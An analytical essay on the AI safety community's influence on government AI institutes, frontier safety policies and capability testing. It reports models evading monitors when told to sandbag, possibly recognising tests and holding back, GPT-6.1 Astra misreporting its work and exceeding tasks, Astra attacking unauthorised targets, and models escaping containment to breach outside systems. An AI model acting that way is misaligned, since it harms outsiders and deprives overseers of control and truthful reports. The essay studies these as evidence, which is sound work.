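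The fellowships that Open Philanthropy helped to fund are weak evidence of the AI safety community's influence on the UK institute, because they placed people in Washington. The community's clearest contribution in London was expertise: it had researchers who had already thought about how to test models for catastrophic risks, and the new institute needed such people quickly. This gave the community real influence over what the institute tested, but the community did not come close to capturing it.

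The role of the company heads is harder to classify. The community had helped to fund or staff all three companies, so a defender could give it indirect credit if the heads' warnings persuaded Sunak. A defender who does so must also give the community a share of the blame for the harm these companies do.

### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest account of the institute's early testing and draws on two years of evaluations. The institute's researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another, with the two released six months apart. Some developers had clearly learned to build much stronger safeguards, though others had not necessarily done the same.

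The institute also tested skills that a model would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested could not do this. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60%. These tests measure whether a model can carry out the necessary steps, not whether it would try to or could get past a real company's defences.

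The British institute's best-known result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled person about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. A simulation may be easier than a real attack, where staff might notice the intruder and respond. But unlike a set of short questions, it tests whether a model can combine many skills over a long operation.

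The AI Security Institute has also estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading closed ones. By its estimate, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable in cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

This estimate suggests a limit to how much good the institute can do by helping companies strengthen their safeguards. People who download a model can often remove its safeguards. A fix that stops a closed model from assisting with a cyberattack may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, until an open model can give similar help. That delay could still be valuable if organisations use it to repair their systems.

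### Who acted on the findings

Most of this work has reached at least the second level of success, uptake. Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, has users in several other national institutes and among independent evaluators, including some in the US. The institute also provided the secretariat for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Bengio chairs the report, which brought together representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The table shows the levels that some of the institute's other results have reached.

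| Result | Highest level with good evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how far open models lag | Output | Whether anyone changed plans because of it |
| Flaws found in companies' safeguards | Changed decision | How many the companies fixed, and whether this prevented any attacks |
| Tests of Mythos Preview | Changed decision | Whether businesses improved their defences |
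| Letter to the prime minister about control of AI | Uptake, and probably changed decision | How much of his response was due to the letter |

The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from people with an interest in the institute's success. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Narayan (2026) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the institute helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

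Companies probably fixed some of these flaws, since they have little reason to ignore a detailed report on how to break their product. But the institute keeps much of its research private, and without a public list of flaws and fixes, outsiders cannot tell how often companies fix the flaws it reports. They also cannot tell how many of the flaws the companies' own teams would have found. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it tested, so any fixes had not solved the general problem.

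The Mythos tests had a more visible effect. On 15 April 2026, two ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Ministers might have written something anyway, because Anthropic's announcement had already attracted a lot of attention. But the institute gave them a source other than the company selling the model, which made the warning more credible because companies can gain from exaggerating their products' power.

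The institute's influence was clearest in November. Its directors briefed Burnham on the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they concluded AI's abilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

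Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on principles for keeping AI under human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

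This looks like a changed decision at the highest level of government, on the risk the community was founded to address. But Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and the previous week a cyberattack, apparently carried out with help from AI, had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He may already have decided to act when he asked the institute to publish its letter. Most of the measures he announced are also still only plans.

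There is no sign yet of a law requiring companies to cooperate. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the government's proposals created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Independent judgments of the institute are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective, and DSIT, then its parent department, called it the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. No auditor appears to have published an assessment of whether its results justify its cost. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote to the institute in September to complain that it had left his committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months,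 and had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The dispute concerns only one inquiry, but it matters because the institute keeps much of its work secret and so depends heavily on Parliament for outside scrutiny.

### The American institute

The US set up its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden, within the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, as CIO Dive reported. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards agency, and became the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

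At first this looked like a change of emphasis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

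In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the standards agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

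The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

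The centre is part of the administration's system for testing advanced models before release, and the White House thought American reviews important enough to delay British ones. Its findings may therefore affect more decisions than they did when the public could read them. But if the centre doesn't publish them, nobody outside government can judge whether its tests are any good, and defenders of the community have little evidence for counting the centre as a success.

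### The international network

The national institutes also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the AI Security Institute, the network met and then, in February 2026, described where its members agreed about evaluating AI and which questions were still open. Agreement on methods would let one country rely on another's tests, but publishing a discussion does not show that this has happened.

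Some countries also cooperate directly. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, who helped to organise the visit, describes the British institute as a template for others. In a comment on Dylan Matthews's post, the commenter Henry suggested that Australia might have considered an institute without the community's help. Leung's visit suggests one way the community's early work in London could have had effects elsewhere, though it does not show that Australia would otherwise have done nothing.

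### Catastrophic risk after the name changes

When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name, critics expected the institute's work to narrow. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse.

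Hogarth replied that the institute had concentrated on security from the start. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* also quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who thought the government was shifting from safety to national security. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory because it saw AI models themselves as a security risk.

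Research on catastrophic risk continued after the British change. In 2026 the institute still listed alignment, human control of AI and models' ability to act autonomously among its research areas. In February its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, announced its first grants and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. The directors' letter in November was about losing control of AI, which has little to do with fraud or ordinary crime. People who wanted the institute to study bias had more reason to feel let down.

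The American case is less clear. Weapons and cyberattacks remained on the centre's official agenda after 2025, but Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks did not include AI escaping human control. Someone who considers loss of control the greatest danger would say that the centre dropped an important part of its work when it was first renamed. Its later troubles threaten the rest of that work more seriously, because even a well-chosen research agenda needs money, a permanent director and staff who can publish their findings.

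## Dangerous-capability testing as an expected practice

When OpenAI let ARC Evals test GPT-4 in early 2023, it was unusual for a developer to have outsiders look for dangerous abilities before release. By late 2026 most leading developers had written policies that called for such tests, and lawmakers in Europe and the US had put parts of the practice into law.

### From a proposal to a promise

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made the general case for testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed combining dangerous-capability tests with alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to do harm. Developers would use both to decide whether to train or release a model and how closely to guard it, and the results would also inform policymakers.

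The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of them, Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and Jade Leung, could soon put the proposal into practice through their roles at the British taskforce and institute.

In September 2023 Anthropic went further than a research paper, which binds nobody, by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first *frontier safety policy*, a developer's written statement of which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It sorted models into levels of danger and committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a level before the company had the matching safeguards. The community contributed directly to the idea through the blog post, one of whose writers also wrote *Have we already lost?*. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

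In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, to test its models against them, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them. The policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

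### From promises to laws

A company that broke its Seoul promise faced no penalty. Three later texts have more legal force.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Independent experts, at the European Commission's invitation | Developers who sign must test their most capable models for severe risks, apply safeguards and report serious incidents. Signing is optional, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding |
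| SB 53, California, September 2025 | State senator Scott Wiener | Large developers must publish a safety policy and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Much the same as California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027 |

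Neither American law sets the thresholds. California makes a developer follow its own policy but lets it rewrite that policy if it publishes the new version and explains the change. A developer can therefore reduce its legal duties by weakening its policy. California's maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is also small for companies of this size.

European rules may have had more effect on what developers assess. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for the same four risks that the EU code names: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code is probably why OpenAI again has a written standard for a danger similar to persuasion, though the company may have had other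 reasons.

### How many developers have a policy

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight had missed the February deadline.

METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published a safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the six may have published one since. IBM had only summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung's policy covered AI that runs on its devices.

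OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies, so the practice covers a larger share of the most powerful models than 12 out of 20. The gaps still matter because weaker developers are not far behind. The AI Security Institute found that two open models were only months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. Zhipu makes one, and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, makes the other.

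A count of policies also doesn't measure their quality, and METR warns that listing a policy is not an endorsement. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people. The institute wants much stricter rules than developers do, so its grades reflect a demanding standard.

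### How OpenAI's policy works

A frontier safety policy has four parts: a threshold, a test for it, a safeguard, and a decision-maker. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in force when GPT-6 Astra was released shows how these parts work together.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out or aiding cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without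 human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers before releasing it. It chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold, and can ask experts to investigate further. It tests a version that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it do more.

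A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. One at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outsiders have no vote, and OpenAI promises outside evaluations only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

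OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, so its policy was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out this obvious omission. OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### The finding about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

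OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

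OpenAI released Astra two days later with limits. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first, and other defenders were to get access later. Ordinary users got a version that refuses many cyber requests, and refuses more of them if OpenAI considers the account risky. Automatic monitors could also stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI admitted that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

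Whether OpenAI followed its own policy is less clear. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, but it continued smaller experiments during that time and did not halt all development of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Astra results and the breach of Hugging Face as reasons for the slowdown, so the capability tests were not the only cause. On 18 August the company was still rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

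A strict reader would say that OpenAI should have stopped until it had finished the standard. OpenAI could answer that the controls of 7 August were the missing standard. That defence is reasonable, but it means the company set the standard in the same week it needed to meet it.

It is also unclear how much authority the testers have. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI denies.

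Astra's results also show why it matters who does the testing.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refused forbidden requests for cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI: tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute: completed an unauthorised attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra was much safer than Sol on OpenAI's tests, but on the British institute's tests it was more likely to attack targets it had no permission to touch, and in some runs it went ahead after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The scenarios also differed, so both results can be right.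 But anyone with only OpenAI's figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Decisions that tests changed

The clearest case of a test changing a decision came four weeks later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with anyone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

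Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model more likely to keep going when a task became difficult. The company then had to choose between more persistence and more confidence that the model would not do something unauthorised.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the scrapped launch a rare case of a major developer withholding a model for safety reasons. OpenAI confirmed the decision in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The case is good evidence for the third level of success, a changed decision.

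However, the case supports alignment tests more than dangerous-capability tests. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, while GPT-6 Astra crossed a Critical capability threshold and went on sale anyway. Nobody knows whether holding GPT-6.1 back prevented any harm, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work.

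On 18 November OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI sold to the public after rating it High for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and accepted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Its willingness to accept that loss is evidence that it acted on its test results.

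Critics think such limits do not last. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, two weeks after restricting its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, OpenAI was selling comparable abilities to everyone. The objection overlooks the stricter refusals, which are meant to keep ordinary customers from using those abilities in full. But refusals protect people only if users can't talk the model out of them, and both GPT-6.2 models were at first easier to talk out of their rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted them before release. Both models also left out obstacles more often when they reported on their work, a fault similar to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1.

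### Models that recognise a test

A threshold is useful only if a test can show when a model has crossed it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's tests can still do this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and its results on biological risks are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's high-level tests showed a slight decline, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found mixed results, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

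Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model noticed the tests and held back. There are more ordinary explanations, since the evaluators did not all measure the same thing and a model can improve at one task while getting worse at another. But OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) gives his worry some support. It reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had not seen the model hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, and that the model was following instructions in these experiments.

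The Preparedness Framework's answer to deliberate underperformance is to assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. If developers applied this rule strictly, they would have to treat many models as dangerous without proof, which would be expensive and would mean relying on caution instead of measurement.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against the norm is that Anthropic, which did the most to start it, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version, 3.1.

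The pledge gave the first policy its force. Without it, a developer can test a model, find it dangerous, publish the result and carry on. The change also confirms the doubts that *Have we already lost?* raised about such commitments. California's law was already in effect, but it does not forbid developers from weakening their own policies.

The usual argument for such a change is that a careful developer who pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than a rule that simply lets OpenAI match a rival, but the protection it promises still depends partly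 on how its competitors behave.

Companies' actions later in 2026 did not match their earlier promises. Anthropic, which no longer had a pledge to pause, delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. So pauses still happened after the loss of a written promise, but outsiders had no rule for judging when a pause was due or whether it had been long enough.

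### Incidents during testing

The breach of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 was one of several incidents in which AI models reached outside systems. OpenAI later disclosed that another model had accessed a database in Australia's health system and that its systems had interacted inappropriately with American and Australian government websites. On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access, and contacted a public chatbot. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the AI Security Institute have also disclosed cases in which models under test reached real organisations.

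There is a serious argument that these incidents count against the norm itself. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer gives it tools, tells it to attack something and, under a policy like OpenAI's, uses a version that rarely refuses. Following the policy more faithfully therefore makes the test more dangerous. If the model escapes, it may harm a company that never agreed to take part. This risk was small in 2023 because models were poor hackers, but it grows with the ability the test is meant to measure.

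Most of the evidence from the Hugging Face breach points to poor execution, though. OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the breach. It also admits that it did not monitor all of its models' training runs and tool use, because it concentrated on those it thought most dangerous. When it later replayed the agents' activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at the point about 30 minutes after their escape. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

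The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The September incident is a better test because nobody planned it. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. Yet OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Detection had improved a good deal by September, but the response was still slow. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

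The written policy was also at fault. OpenAI's framework required High-level cyber models to have safeguards against misbehaviour when the company used them internally on a large scale, and against misuse when it released them. It had much less detail on keeping a model contained while researchers tested it. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A company could have followed every rule about when to test and still had an accident like this one.

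Defenders could argue with some justification that the incidents show testing is useful, since they revealed dangerous behaviour before these models reached the public. OpenAI used the breach to design the test in which Sol targeted surrounding systems and Astra did not, and it tightened security across its research. But a test is supposed to give warning without hurting anyone, and this one did some harm to Hugging Face. The lesson also came from investigating an accident, so it is little evidence that the scores the test was designed to produce are useful.

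On balance, the incidents are a failure of containment, which some policies had neglected and OpenAI had carried out badly. They show that testing can harm outsiders, and a fair account of the practice has to count that harm against it. They do not show that developers would be safer if they knew less about what their models can do.

### From release to training

OpenAI responded by moving its checks to an earlier stage. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before they continue it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI conceded that nobody can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it was training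 its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed extending this to the whole industry. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed any of these limits. To set them, OpenAI favours a combination of tests including *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal leaves open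 who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

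## Whether it would have happened anyway, who gets the credit and whether it helped

Members of the AI safety community had a part in the training programmes, the evaluators, the government institutes and the practice of testing. That does not yet show that the community's strategy caused these results, or that they did any good. Arguments about its record often run three questions together:

- Would the result have happened without the community?
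- If several people or groups were needed, how should they share the credit?
- Was the net effect good?

Marius Hobbhahn credited Apollo Research to MATS, a grant, encouragement from colleagues and its first donors. If all four were necessary, each can truthfully be given full credit for Apollo, and the credit adds up to 400%. Credit can also add up to zero. If either of two advisers could have persuaded a minister alone, neither made a difference individually, although together they did.

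Judging the past requires dividing credit, because crediting Apollo in full to both MATS and the grantmaker counts one success twice. A funder deciding where to give next can skip this step and ask only what its money would change. People can also agree on who caused something but disagree about whether it helped, as they do about RLHF, the technique of training models on human ratings.

### Bringing a result forward

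Many results would have happened without the community, but later. Suppose a testing institute opens at the start of 2023 and helps companies fix 50 serious flaws a year until the end of 2032, 500 in all.

| When the institute would have opened without the community | Fixes by the end of 2032 that are due to the community |
|---|---|
| Never | 500 |
| Two years later | 100 |
| At the same time | 0 |

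If the institute would have opened in 2025 anyway, a defender who claims credit for all 500 fixes exaggerates by a factor of five, because only the 100 early fixes depended on its opening sooner. Those 100 may still account for more than a fifth of the total value if other countries copy the institute's methods, or less if the models of 2023 were too weak to do much damage.

The same reasoning applies to harm. People who brought the chatbot boom forward by two years are responsible for two extra years of competition, not for every chatbot.

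### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

Political results are especially hard to trace to their causes. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article by Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and grassroots work, and Congress passed their law in 2010. Supporters of cap-and-trade for carbon emissions made a similar effort for more than a decade, with an Oscar-winning film and the backing of large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

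They also warned that many groups claim to have been decisive whenever a law passes, though no campaign succeeds because of one organisation. Early victories can rouse the opposition, and some reforms don't last. American airline deregulation survived strong resistance, while the tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone. The American AI safety institute, which has changed its name twice and stopped publishing its research, may not last either.

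Teles and Schmitt recommended judging a funder's whole portfolio over the longest practical period, or how well advocates adapt, instead of single campaigns. They described evaluation as a craft that depends on knowing the politics and the people. This is a problem for AI safety because the people who know the politics best usually belong to the community or have quarrelled with it. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quoted Teles and Schmitt but came to a different conclusion and defended rigour.

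### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Some methods try to evaluate programmes rigorously when there are too few cases for statistics. White and Phillips (2012), in *Attribution of cause and effect with small n*, found that several of these methods share the same core steps. The evaluator writes down how the programme was supposed to work, lists rival explanations, and collects evidence for and against each.

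Contribution analysis, which John Mayne first set out while working at Canada's audit office, is one such method. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, set four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result:

1. There is a plausible account, called a theory of change, of how the programme would bring the result about.
2. The people running the programme did what they had planned.
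3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. Other influences made no significant contribution, or the evaluator has recognised their share.

Contribution analysis has six steps. The evaluator states the question, sets out the theory of change and its risks, gathers existing evidence, looks for weak links, seeks new evidence about those links, and revises the account. A programme that passes is called a "contributory cause", a term TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* takes from a later paper by Mayne and a colleague. According to Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), the method does not suit questions about return on investment or strict attribution. It can therefore show that the community helped, but not that the community's money would have done less good elsewhere.

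Process tracing means examining a single case more closely for the evidence that each explanation would have left. A hoop test can rule an explanation out. If a company finished its safety policy before anyone in the community had proposed one, the proposal cannot have caused it. Passing the test proves little, since several explanations may pass. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports one explanation. A memo in which managers gave the proposal as their reason would nearly settle the matter, but its absence would prove little, because managers do not always write down their reasons.

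Suppose, for illustration, that a memo like this would turn up in 20% of cases where the proposal was the cause and 1% of cases where it was not. For an evaluator who starts out undecided, finding the memo raises the probability that the proposal was the cause from 50% to about 95%. Searching and finding nothing lowers it only to about 45%.

### Frontier safety policies as a worked example

Contribution analysis can be tried on frontier safety policies. The question is whether the community made a difference to their existence and effects.

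| Link in the theory of change | Evidence | Other influences | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community members propose such policies | A blog post set out the idea, and one of its writers has discussed it since | Few | Strong |
| A developer adopts the idea | Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023 | Anthropic's leaders were already worried about AI | Strong |
| Other developers follow | OpenAI published a policy three months later, and 16 companies promised to at Seoul | Public alarm after ChatGPT, pressure from governments, a wish to avoid stricter rules | Moderate |
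| Governments write parts of the practice into law | The EU, California and New York have done so | Lawmakers' own aims | Weak |
| Developers act on their policies | OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after tests of its cyber abilities | The risk to OpenAI of selling a hacking tool | Moderate |
| The world is safer | None that separates the policies from other causes | Many | Very weak |

The community very probably helped bring about the policies. Even without it, developers would have come under pressure to publish something after ChatGPT, so its main effect may have been that the policies came sooner and were built around capability thresholds.

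The people who drafted the later policies could give better evidence about the middle links, because they would know what they based them on. Comparing companies would help less, because those without a full policy, such as Mistral AI and IBM, differ from the leading developers in many ways besides their ties to the community.

The last link, from safety policies to less harm, matters most. Mayne points out that evaluators of a vaccination programme can sometimes just count vaccinations, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccination produces immunity. Nobody has shown that written safety policies prevent disasters, so counting policies can't replace measuring harm.

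### The symmetry argument

Anthropic is a success in this example, but a defender who credits the community with Anthropic's safety policy must also count the company's part in the race to build more powerful AI. A broader version of this problem came up in March 2026, when readers discussed a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's case for field-building. One reader said that field-building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

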